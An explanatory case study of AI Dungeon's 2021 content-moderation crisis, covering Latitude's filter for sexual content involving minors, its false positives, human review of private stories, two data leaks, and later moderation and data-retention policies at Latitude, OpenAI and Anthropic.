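# Latitude and AI Dungeon: a case study in deployment policy and platform responsibility

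## What happened to AI Dungeon in 2021?

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text, writes the story as the player goes. Nick Walton built the first version at a hackathon in spring 2019, while an undergraduate at Brigham Young University. He later founded a company, Latitude, with his brother Alan to run it. From 2020 the game depended on GPT-3, a model that Latitude rented from OpenAI. In April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter meant to stop the game from producing sexual content involving minors. The filter also blocked innocent text, and Latitude announced that it would review flagged stories. Within days, much of the game's community had turned against the company.

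Latitude had about 20 employees at the time, and its game was a small product by later standards. But it was built on an arrangement that has since become common, in which one company trains a model, another builds an app on it, and the public writes the prompts.

### From OpenAI's model to the player's screen

OpenAI was the model provider, the company that trains a model and rents it out. It trained GPT-3 on a huge body of text from the web, online book libraries and Wikipedia. The model at this stage, before any customer adapts it, is called the base model. Latitude was the app developer, the company that builds a product on the rented model. It adapted GPT-3 by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts to suit one product. Walton had fine-tuned an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-2, on stories he scraped from the gamebook site ChooseYourStory.com, according to the history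 of the game in 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. In Latitude's *AI Dungeon*, the announcement of the new version, he wrote that the company spent several weeks working with OpenAI, running tests and fine-tuning GPT-3 on the game's own data.

An AI Dungeon player begins with a short opening passage and types an action or a line of narration. The game's software adds that line to a stretch of the story so far (eventually the last eight exchanges) and any facts the player has pinned to keep in the model's input, then sends all of this text to the model. With GPT-3, it does this through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send text to another company's model and get text back. The model returns a plausible continuation, which the game displays. On the next turn, the software sends that continuation back to the model as part of the story, along with the player's new input.

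AI Dungeon does not keep track of places, characters and permitted moves as an ordinary game does, so its designers could not exclude a subject simply by leaving it out. Walton told Utah Business that with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to work out how to add constraints. Players can also stop, edit and retry each reply, as *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* describes, so a sentence may be the player's, the model's, or the model's with the player's corrections. Because the model needs the story's text to continue it, even unpublished stories, which players had not shared with other players, reached OpenAI's computers.

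### The terms on which Latitude had GPT-3

The version that made the game famous came out in December 2019 and ran on the full-sized GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the month before for anyone to download and run. Walton put his code on Google Colab, a free service for running programs on Google's servers. He told Publishers Weekly that 100,000 people played in the first week (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). The bill for transferring the model's files reached $50,000 in three days, which pushed him towards a commercial version. By February 2020 the game had passed a million players.

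OpenAI instead kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it, partly because, as OpenAI (2020) explained when it launched the API, this made it easier to respond to misuse. On 11 June 2020, the day of the launch, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) listed Latitude among the organisations already testing the service, along with the legal technology company Casetext, Reddit and Middlebury College. Most accounts date GPT-3's arrival in the game to July, but 50 Years of Text Games dates it to June; the weeks of testing probably explain the difference. Paying subscribers got the new model under the name Dragon, and everyone else played on a weaker one called Griffin.

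Access came with a usage policy, OpenAI's rules on what customers and their users could do with the model. By September 2020, OpenAI required a review of every app before it went live. Reviewers asked, among other things, how open-ended the app was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI described apps that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts as "especially susceptible to misuse", a description that fit AI Dungeon almost exactly. It named content filtering and active monitoring among the possible safeguards.

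OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, Tom Simonite reported in WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (7 May 2021). Meanwhile, OpenAI presented the game in its marketing as an example of what its technology could do. Simonite gives no reason for the exemption. According to *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account on Latitude's help site, OpenAI's filters ruled out sex and fantasy violence. That is a likely reason, since an adventure game is hard to imagine without fantasy violence.

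On 25 March 2021, a month before the trouble began, OpenAI described its safeguards in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). More than 300 apps now used the model. OpenAI said that it reviewed all of them, watched for signs of misuse, and had a content filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. Such a filter is a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a prohibited category. OpenAI had set this one to err on the side of caution, which produced more false positives (permitted text flagged as prohibited). The requirement to use the filter did not cover open-ended apps with large audiences, although these were the largest risk by OpenAI's own description.

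### April to August 2021

Latitude had received early warnings about the game's sexual content. WIRED found that within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged on the game's Reddit forum that players had sent him sexual output that made them uncomfortable, and said the company was working on filtering. In the early months, players also posted that the game sometimes brought children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that filtered out replies containing certain words, and it banned some players whom staff had found producing the prohibited content. In February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company would rather help players avoid what they did not want to see than clamp down.

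On Monday 26 April Latitude began testing a new filter without telling anyone. Players writing sexual stories started to get an error message saying that the AI did not know what to say, and they worked out roughly what triggered it. Latitude explained the change in a post the next day. ActuIA, a French AI news site, quotes the opening, in which the company said it had released the test system "yesterday". Latitude said it had zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors but would still allow sex between consenting adults, violence and profanity. It also said it would review flagged content to improve the system, enforce its policies and comply with the law. VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes the company admitting that the lack of notice had caught players and volunteer moderators "off guard".

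Players who spoke to reporters were angry that the filter misfired, that it applied to unpublished stories as well as shared ones, and that it brought human review, in which staff or contractors read users' text to check flags or label data. In one much-repeated case, the filter flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Few of these players defended the prohibited content. A player called Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told WIRED that the community felt "betrayed", though she and others accepted the policing of public stories. One Discord user quoted by Utah Business thought almost everyone could accept this ban but feared the ones that might follow. Another player, who used the game to work through their own experience of childhood abuse, told VICE that the changes did not feel like an effort to protect people like them.

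The figures come mostly from a Utah Business article published about three weeks after the filter appeared. The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, had dropped to 2.6 and was still falling. Moderators of an unofficial Discord server had effectively shut it for a while so they could sleep. A rival called NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-source model outside OpenAI's control. Its Discord server grew from no members to more than 6,000 in a few days, before it had a product even in early testing.

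These numbers are better evidence of players' anger than of how much business Latitude lost. Players were deliberately driving the rating down, and joining a Discord server is free. Reports of cancelled subscriptions came from the players themselves. Still, customers had a potential alternative. In under a week, a group of them had gathered around an unreleased competitor, and its main attraction was a model whose provider could not impose a filter.

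Latitude lost its exemption in May. A spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI now required the company to use OpenAI's filtering technology. Players' stories were also exposed twice, once through a security flaw and once through a contractor labelling data for OpenAI, which added to the distrust. The dispute was settled in August, when Latitude ended human review of unpublished stories and agreed with OpenAI that text caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game.

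### Who noticed first?

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of how the episode began. OpenAI told WIRED within weeks of the events that a new monitoring system had revealed in April that some players were using the game to generate the prohibited content, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said its chief executive, Sam Altman. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, also credits OpenAI with the discovery in an essay for the New York Times, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*.

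According to Latitude, the company became aware "in early 2021" that players were publishing such stories, and it raised the issue with OpenAI itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit the material and gave Latitude the choice of adopting OpenAI's filters or building its own in very little time. Latitude agreed with the prohibition. Latitude writes that it built its own filters because OpenAI's would have ruined the game, and that it believed OpenAI might otherwise shut it down.

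The accounts conflict less than they appear to. Latitude's account concerns published stories, which its staff and any player could see. OpenAI's monitoring presumably covered the traffic through its API, where published and unpublished text looked alike. Latitude may therefore have raised the problem with published stories in the winter, and OpenAI may have found a larger one in April. This is a guess, because neither account dates the first message between the companies. The disagreement over the rules is also partly about wording. Utah Business reported that the content already violated OpenAI's terms, whereas Latitude remembers a new prohibition. In its September 2020 rules, OpenAI did not mention sexual content, but it threatened to cut off uses that caused psychological harm and apps with too few guardrails.

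OpenAI's account has the advantage of dating from the time. Latitude's page has no date beyond a 2023 copyright line, and the company wrote it after changing its main supplier, when it had reason to stress OpenAI's part. But Latitude also admits faults of its own, calling its filter "poorly executed" and conceding that it wrongly banned some players. Neither company disputes that the game was producing the content, that this had to stop, or that OpenAI wanted action quickly. As for which company noticed first, WIRED gathered evidence that players had been reporting the problem in public more than a year before either company's account begins.

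### How the episode became a case study

The Trust & Safety Foundation, the sister charity of a professional association for content moderators, included the game in a series of studies produced with the think tank behind the technology blog Techdirt. The blog republished the study as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. The series is meant to be neutral, and the study leaves five questions open. How can a company moderate a tool whose purpose is to keep generating text? What should it do when people will almost certainly use a powerful system in unexpected ways? Should the standards for published content also apply to content that stays private with the user? How well does a blocklist work against a program with unlimited output? How can a company keep users from using such a system to produce abusive content?

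That last one treats users as the source of the danger, although the study reports that the game sometimes produced sexual content unprompted. The study also wrongly dates the content problems from the arrival of GPT-3, which would make them a side effect of a stronger model. WIRED traced complaints to the game's first months, when it still ran on GPT-2, so the stronger model cannot have introduced them.

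The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the episode as *Incident 402*. The entry is based on a single WIRED report, although VICE, Utah Business and others also covered the events. Anyone who learns of the case from the database therefore gets OpenAI's version of who found the problem, but not Latitude's later reply.

The entry also gives three different accounts of who did what to whom. Its title says that players "manipulated" the game. Its machine-assigned classification, based on an MIT taxonomy of AI risks, names the AI as the cause, marks the outcome as unintentional and files the case under exposure to toxic content. Its summary line says that OpenAI developed a system "which harmed Latitude", with a blank where the deployer's name should be. The blank is probably a display fault, because the same catalogue's company page, AI Incident Database's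 *Latitude*, lists Latitude as developer, deployer and injured party.

Each label describes part of the episode. Some players steered the game towards the content, while others encountered it without asking for it. Members of the game's community discovered unsafe text in the fine-tuning data and alerted the company. Latitude then found that the base model contained such text too, and admitted that it had banned some players over passages they had not written. The entry's list of harmed parties omits those players and the people whose private stories strangers read. The entry also does not use the taxonomy's separate heading for privacy and security.

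Other catalogues offer little to check this against. Searches for AI Dungeon by name found no entry in AIAAIC's independent public list of AI incidents and controversies, or in the monitor described in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which identifies incidents automatically from international news coverage. An entry could exist in either under another title.

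## Why did the filter block so many innocent stories?

Latitude had tried filtering by vocabulary before April 2021. According to WIRED, some players noticed that the optional safe mode improved the game's erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. For a time in 2020, players also saw the game replace every use of the word "rape" with "respect", an experiment that Latitude dropped. Safe mode removed some of the words people use for sex, and the replacement presumably made the sentences around it nonsensical, but neither filter dealt with what a story was about.

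### What the new filter stopped and missed

The ban that the April filter enforced also covered suggestive content and fantasy characters who appear to be minors, according to the announcement that Utah Business quotes.

In practice, the filter also blocked innocent stories. Besides the eight-year-old laptop, VICE describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged right after the player used the word "fuck". In another story, the same player was a mother, and the filter barred the AI from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. TechSpot (2021) reports that the filter also flagged a line of dialogue about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". Walton told VICE that the flags on the ballerina and mother stories were errors, and that Latitude was working on a way for players to report such flags.

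The filter also missed some prohibited text. VICE saw players' screenshots of passages that the filter should have stopped, and TechSpot reproduces a complaint that the AI itself was still producing such content.

Latitude published no error rate, so it is hard to say how often the filter went wrong. Screen Rant (2021) judged that it mostly worked and that false flags "seem to be the exception". Players' screenshots suggest otherwise, but players post failures, not the hundreds of turns on which nothing happens. Latitude later conceded that even players who understood the policy had difficulty creating stories because of false positives.

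Latitude did not publish the filter's design. It called the filter an automated system in its announcement and, years later on its help site, "a simple filter solution" launched in a rush. Techdirt describes it as a blocklist. But the announcement also mentions content "flagged by the model", which could mean a trained classifier or could just be loose wording.

Players inferred the rest. TV Tropes' *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2*, a fan-edited page and therefore weak evidence, lists as triggers numbers below 18, children, school, animals and the word "melon". It adds that Latitude exempted animals because the filter was breaking the game's own starting prompts. The number would explain the laptop, and the family words would explain the mother. The ballerina suggests, though this is also a guess, that the filter looked for combinations, perhaps a swear word or sexual word near any word that could indicate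 a child, even if the two were unrelated.

### Why word matching fails on fiction

Latitude's rule depended on what characters did, with whom, and how old they were. A keyword filter can only check whether certain words occur, or occur near each other, and the relevant words are common in fiction. Characters have ages, parents and schools, and in stories for adults they also swear and have sex. If a father swears when he drops the cake at his daughter's birthday party, the scene combines a reference to a child with profanity, which a keyword filter could flag. Latitude could have shortened the word list to allow such scenes, but the filter would then have missed more of what it was built to catch.

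Matching strings of letters can also block innocent words that happen to contain a banned one. This is called the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. Latitude had a similar problem with Banned Words, a feature that let players make chosen words less likely to appear. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?* explains that a player who banned "car" might also suppress "cartoon", "carry" and "scar", while other forms of "car" still turned up. Latitude eventually removed the feature and told players to give the model written instructions instead.

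AI Dungeon's software wrote much of the text, which created a problem that ordinary forums do not have. Utah Business found that the AI wrote most of the pornographic material, supplying the detail even when a player had prompted it. Sometimes it produced such material unprompted, as players had complained since the early months.

Players could also lose their accounts this way over words they had not written. Each turn, the model receives its last reply along with the rest of the story, so a filter that checks this text can flag a player for a passage the AI produced. TV Tropes describes players hurrying to undo or rewrite any reply that mentioned a child, however innocently, before they took another turn. Latitude has not confirmed the mechanism, although it says the first version of the filter used "algorithmic banning".

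### How much of the game was sexual

The best figures on what players were writing come from *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a report by a security researcher who used the name AetherDevSecOps. The researcher analysed stories from 15 to 18 April 2021 that a security flaw had exposed. The full set held 343,000 adventures and 12 million actions. The researcher excluded AI-written text, opening prompts, multiplayer games, copied adventures and any adventure beyond a user's fifth, which left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million player actions. Of these adventures, 46.3% were "not safe for work" and 31.4% were explicit.

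The count relied on a word list. If a player typed a word that the researcher considered exclusively sexual, even once, the whole adventure counted as explicit. Words that "can go either way" made it count as not safe for work. The researcher called both percentages lower bounds because the list was not exhaustive. A short list misses some sexual stories, as does leaving out the AI's text, but a list that includes ambiguous words also counts some stories that are not sexual, so the percentages are not necessarily lower bounds. The researcher also wrote of "almost half of the userbase", although the figure is a share of adventures, not people. The count also doesn't measure how many stories broke the rule about minors.

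Even so, the figures help explain why the filter blocked so many innocent stories. If players typed a sexual or ambiguous word in between a third and a half of all adventures, those adventures already contained half of a suspicious combination, and a mention of a schoolteacher or a ten-year-old car could complete it.

### Small error rates, many stories

A filter can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it flags a story. This example uses the researcher's total of 188,000 adventures, but the other numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that 0.1% of the adventures, or 188, break the rule, and that the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

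- It catches about 169 of the 188 violations.
- It also flags about 1,878 of the 187,812 innocent stories.
- Of some 2,047 flags in all, about 8% are right.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. The one published figure to compare with the assumed 0.1% comes from Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022). In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, they found sexual content involving minors in 0.24% of randomly sampled text from OpenAI's services. Those samples were pieces of text from many products, so the figure does not apply directly to adventures in one game. Using 0.24% in the same calculation raises the share of correct flags to about 18%, which still leaves more than four false flags for every correct one.

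The example also treats each story as a single check, whereas a filter in AI Dungeon ran throughout play. The researcher's adventures averaged about 21 player actions. Suppose the filter wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent actions. An innocent story of 21 actions would then have about a 97.9% chance (0.999^21) of avoiding a flag, so roughly 2% of innocent stories would be falsely flagged, or close to 3,900 of those in the sample. Someone who plays ten such stories would have about a 19% chance of getting at least one false flag. Screen Rant's impression and the players' anger are therefore compatible, because false flags can be rare on any one turn and still affect a large part of a devoted community.

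This second calculation assumes that errors fall at random, but they probably did not. A story with a child character would set off the filter repeatedly, while other stories might never set it off. The filter would then block fewer players than the calculation implies, but some of them would be unable to play at all, much like the player whose character was a mother.

### August 2021: a cheaper mistake

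A better word list would not have solved this. According to TV Tropes, Latitude replaced word matching with a classifier at the end of July 2021. Players liked the classifier no better. They reported more false positives and could no longer trace a block to a particular word.

The mid-August agreement with OpenAI helped because Latitude's own models now took over a story after it was flagged. Latitude expected the agreement to reduce incorrect flags, since it no longer had to enforce filters broader than its own content policy.

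Techdirt notes that Latitude acknowledged its own models, which handled the rerouted requests, would respond more slowly. The writing probably got worse too, since many subscribers were paying for GPT-3 and rerouted requests went to a different model. One veteran told WIRED that GPT-3's arrival had brought a "heavenly" jump in storytelling ability. OpenAI's filter could still make as many mistakes as before, but each mistake now gave the player a slower and perhaps duller paragraph instead of blocking the story. TV Tropes reports that Latitude removed most of its own filter in October, and that triggering the rest no longer affected a player's account.

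### From word lists to written policies

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described the sort of classifier that was replacing word lists. They trained a small GPT model on labelled examples to give a text a separate score in each of eight categories, including sexual content involving minors. The operator decides how high a score must be before the system acts. The classifier did worse on sexual content involving minors than on sexual content as a whole, scoring 0.76 and 0.97 respectively on a public test set. The measure combines missed violations and false positives, and a perfect score is 1.

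A classifier can take context into account but may still rely heavily on a few words. Markov and colleagues deleted words from their training examples for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to 16, or about three words. They judged about 97% of the remaining fragments to be unsafe, so the classifier was mostly relying on relevant words. In fiction, though, those words can be harmless. The paper gives the example of "I will kill you", which its scheme labels as violence although the sentence may be unobjectionable in a story.

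*Lost in Moderation* (2025) summarises an audit that found a similar pattern in OpenAI's later moderation service. Mahomed and colleagues ran synopses of television shows through the service, which flagged a substantial portion of them, and some genres more than others. The shows were broadcast television, so their synopses were presumably much tamer than a private AI Dungeon story.

More recent classifiers are language models that take a written policy and a text as input and classify whether the text breaks the policy. The operator can change the rule by rewriting the policy, without labelling thousands of new examples. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that works this way. A policy for AI Dungeon could state that a child may appear in a story even if there is a swear word nearby, which a word list cannot express.

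The models do not always follow the policy they are given. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), one test policy told models to treat sensitive expressions as safe if they were brief, mild or incidental. Some models still flagged inoffensive text, and the paper concludes that they sometimes fall back on broad ideas of what is unsafe. More detailed policies seem to help. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that fuller instructions brought their flags closer to human judgement. The human annotators also considered several posts safe that Bluesky itself had moderated, so false positives also occur in the moderation of ordinary social media posts.

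The lowest published error rates are very low. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared filtering systems on 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The leading system, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. Others did worse, including Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model that flagged 1.7% of harmless requests and 6.9% of harmless replies.

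These figures are probably too optimistic for a game like AI Dungeon. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, such as a story about a family with a swear word in it, and did not test real traffic. Wrongly flagging none of 300 texts also does not establish an error rate of zero. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the rate in the hypothetical example, would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting that result.

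Latitude's present design reduces the effect of such errors. The company Hive scores each AI output, and AI Dungeon compares the score with a threshold the player chooses: Safe, Moderate or Mature, roughly the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. This replaced the old safe mode, which had let through scenes that made players uncomfortable. The game also prepares several replies at a time, according to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, so if one fails the filter, the player can get another. If each of three innocent replies had an independent 1% chance of rejection, all three would fail once in a million turns on average. The real rate must be higher, because the replies continue the same story and are likely to mention the same children.

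A filter that blocks sexual content involving minors applies even on the Mature setting. Latitude admits in AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* that the filter is "not always 100% accurate". A player who thinks the filter is wrong can press a button and continue the story.

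## Could abuse be prevented without reading private stories?

Under Latitude's April 2021 procedure, an employee could open a flagged story even if the player had never shared it. VICE reported that Latitude explained the steps on its Discord server: the reviewer stopped reading if the flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, the reviewer "may look at the user's other stories" for further signs of prohibited use. Walton said that a Latitude developer did the reading, and only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service.

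That assurance cannot be quite right, because a reviewer has to read a story to know whether it breaks the rules. At the hypothetical error rates used earlier, about 8% of flags were correct, so reviewers would open about eleven permitted stories for each one that broke the rules.

Improving the filter is a good reason among those Latitude gave for the reviews, because a company cannot easily learn how often its filter is wrong unless someone checks what it flags. The legal reason is weaker. The federal reporting statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but does not require them to search for it. It also mostly concerns images and video, although obscenity law can apply to written stories. Latitude later said it also had to review stories by hand to stay compliant with OpenAI. But Latitude stopped in August and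 kept its access to OpenAI's models, so either OpenAI dropped the requirement or the requirement was never as firm as Latitude believed.

Two of the players who spoke to VICE used explicit stories for something close to therapy. One man explored BDSM in the game because his wife did not want to and he would not be unfaithful to her. He said a "broken algorithm" that reacted to unconnected words was a poor excuse for invading his privacy once, let alone for reading his other stories. The other, who had experienced childhood abuse, valued being able to pause or edit a scene at will, and compared the review to learning there had been "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

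The rule that reviewers should stop at a wrong flag protected a player whose story was wrongly flagged when a ballerina swore, but it did little for survivors writing about their own abuse. Their text might actually belong to the prohibited category, in which case the reviewer would judge the flag correct and start reading the rest of their stories.

### Two leaks that had nothing to do with Latitude's reviewers

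A security flaw also exposed players' stories to an outsider. On 18 April 2021, the researcher AetherDevSecOps found that the flaw allowed unpublished stories to be read in bulk. According to *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible*, the researcher copied four days' worth of adventures in a few hours and told Latitude on the 19th. Every adventure since 16 December 2019 had been at risk, and the game held about 50 million adventures. Gizmodo reported that the copied data included usernames and unpublished posts and comments, but no passwords or email addresses. The researcher claimed to have deleted the private data, and Latitude knows of nobody else who used the flaw.

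Latitude fixed the flaw promptly but took nearly six months to notify the affected players. Latitude concedes in *2021 API Vulnerability* that this was too long and says the delay caused the researcher to go public. That is doubtful, because the researcher published on 28 April, nine days after reporting the flaw. The researcher's stated reason was that the same flaw had appeared for a second time, so a private report had evidently not been enough.

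On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to a contractor at Taskup, which worked for OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor's job was to label text so that OpenAI could better detect sexual content involving minors. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the game's data "without our knowledge or permission". The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player, but never released it. That player may have typed real names and places into a story.

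Latitude was late in telling players about this leak too. It blames the delay on its lawyers, who advised waiting until it had finished reporting under European data protection law, and on OpenAI, which at the time had to approve all of Latitude's communications and was slow to do so. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account. Its findings, including that a single contractor was responsible, and its decision to stop sending samples to the vendor are public only because Latitude relayed them.

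Ending Latitude's human review earlier would not have prevented either leak. A more accurate classifier would reduce how often strangers read players' stories because of false flags, but as the Taskup case shows, someone has to read and label examples to train it. Latitude now collects data for its models anonymously and only from players who opt in.

### Latitude's present rules

Latitude's current policy, which it calls the Walls Approach, restricts the AI rather than the player. According to AI Dungeon's help page, the company never moderates unpublished single-player stories. If the filter stops the AI from writing something, the player faces no penalty and no human reviews the case. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* explains that staff read a player's input only with permission, for instance during a support request, or when the player submits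 it as feedback.

Latitude has rules for published content. Before a player can publish a scenario, an AI rates it Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated, and the player can ask for a human to check the rating. Latitude is stricter on Voyage, its 2026 platform for AI-run game worlds. The *Voyage Community Guidelines* allow Mature worlds to be dark and suggestive but ban creators from publishing explicit sexual content. Voyage rates a world by its overall tone instead of by isolated moments, which should avoid some of the errors that word matching caused in 2021. Latitude does not moderate private and unlisted worlds, apart from the limit on the AI.

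Latitude also encrypts stories and tells players, in *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?*, that even its own staff cannot see private content. This guarantee is weaker than that of an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, where only the people in the conversation hold the keys. AI Dungeon has to decrypt a story to show it to the player and has to send the model readable text, so presumably access controls and company rules are what keep staff out.

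Encryption helps if a thief copies the stored files, and Latitude disclosed an intrusion into its storage servers in August 2022. Encryption would probably have helped less against the April 2021 flaw, when the game's own software returned stories to someone who had no right to them. It does not protect against a contractor further down the supply chain who receives readable text.

### The player who keeps trying

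The main weakness of this design is that Latitude doesn't count a player's attempts to get prohibited content, so a player can keep trying without penalty and may eventually get something past the filter. Latitude also loses the chance to notice a player who describes the abuse of a real child.

OpenAI takes the other course with its own products. It bans accounts that try to obtain such fiction, and it says it reports users to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children "when apparent CSAM is involved" (child sexual abuse material). The center is the US clearing house for such reports and passes them on to the police. By that standard, a player who only wrote prohibited fiction would usually be banned but not reported to the police. A ban has limited effect because the player can open another account or run a model on their own computer. Latitude's approach therefore probably loses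 fewer police reports than it first appears, but the few cases it would miss could be very serious.

Players complain when the filter blocks an innocent story, but someone who gets prohibited text in private has no reason to report it. Latitude's statement that players now "rarely have issues" with its filters is therefore evidence about how often they block innocent stories, but little evidence about how often they miss prohibited text.

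A company could try to meet both concerns by reviewing only players with many flagged stories, such as at least five out of twenty. If 2% of innocent stories drew a false flag at random, about one innocent player in 26,000 would reach that threshold. But false flags cluster, so the player whose character was a mother might have reached five within days, and so might a survivor who kept returning to the same subject. A threshold would greatly reduce the amount of reading, but it would concentrate the rest on some of the people with the most reason to object.

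Latitude's choice seems defensible for a text game that already blocks prohibited output. Reading private stories mostly turns up fiction rather than evidence of real abuse, and in 2021 the company could neither review the stories accurately nor keep them secure. The argument is weaker for products that accept photographs or in which people discuss what they intend to do in real life.

### What model providers keep and read

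Latitude's promise covers its own staff, but the text still goes to whichever company runs the model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation as of November 2026, the company keeps abuse-detection logs, which can contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duty to moderate and report. That condition is uncomfortable for a developer that has promised not to read users' private stories. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, offers a similar exemption to customers who cannot permit storage and human review.

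The exemptions have limits. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, regardless of the customer's settings. It can also notify a particular customer that it will retain flagged text for certain models and have people read it. It can do this if it considers it necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that app developers send OpenAI a code for each user, made by scrambling a username or email address. OpenAI can then see that fifty flagged requests came from the same person without learning who it is, while the app developer can match the code to an account. This also makes one person's misuse less likely to disrupt access for everyone else. If Latitude had sent such codes in 2021, OpenAI could have pointed it to particular accounts, although Latitude would still have had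 to decide whether to read those users' stories.

In 2026 the providers disagreed about whether monitoring requires them to store customers' text. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for business customers whose text it had not previously retained. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in controlled circumstances, such as when automated systems flag it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. AI Dungeon's players had no comparable safeguards in 2021.

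OpenAI responded in August by previewing a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's servers or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. In a risk report that month, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic told customers that its own retention requirement would probably be unpopular but was essential. The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic's *Covered Models* announces a phased option, starting in autumn 2026, to keep monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. In the meantime, some customers can go without retention, but chiefly for internal business applications,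 which would exclude a public game.

OpenAI's system would mainly change who reads a player's story. Software still has to process the readable text, and the customer receives the full alert. A company in Latitude's position would therefore face the same decision about reading private stories that Latitude faced in April 2021.

Reporting only aggregate patterns would reveal less. AetherDevSecOps's published data, for example, listed phrases with the number of adventures in which players had typed them, and left out any phrase found in fewer than ten. A company can use counts like these to learn how common a problem is, but not to identify a persistent abuser. Someone must also have access to all the stories to produce the counts.

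### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's procedure for ordinary users of ChatGPT, its chatbot, resembles Latitude's in 2021. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff then read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation and look for any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

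A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 started a dispute over that threshold. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that human reviewers had examined the account and the company had banned the user. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. O'Leary added that, under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police.

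About a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, and some had recommended contacting the police (The Next Web, 2026). Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September allege that the public relations team overruled the safety staff (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. Chief executive Altman had already apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia has since sued as well (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

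The case is the best argument against a policy like Latitude's, under which nobody would have seen the conversations. But OpenAI did detect the account, and people read the conversations. The disagreement was over what the conversations meant, which would be even harder to judge in a game whose players write violent scenes for fun. OpenAI has also faced complaints that it monitors too much. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when the company disclosed that it scans conversations and may refer threats to the police.

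*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, proposes a law requiring providers to report clear threats. It concedes that the law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat may not have been clear, and suggests sending those to an independent body of experts. Companies would no longer have to make the hardest decisions, but another group of strangers would gain access to private conversations.

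## Who was responsible, and what rules for API customers followed?

Who was responsible for what AI Dungeon wrote depends on whether we assign responsibility by who could control the text, who knew of the risk, or who had agreed in a contract to deal with it.

### Who could control the text

Players had the most direct control over any one story. Some asked for the prohibited content, and they are responsible for doing so regardless of what the companies did. But Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, wrote in the essay reprinted by DT Next that such scenes were "sometimes initiated by users, sometimes by the AI itself". A player could delete an unwanted passage only after the AI had written it. Adler also said that the unwanted themes could be traced to training data, and that neither company intended them.

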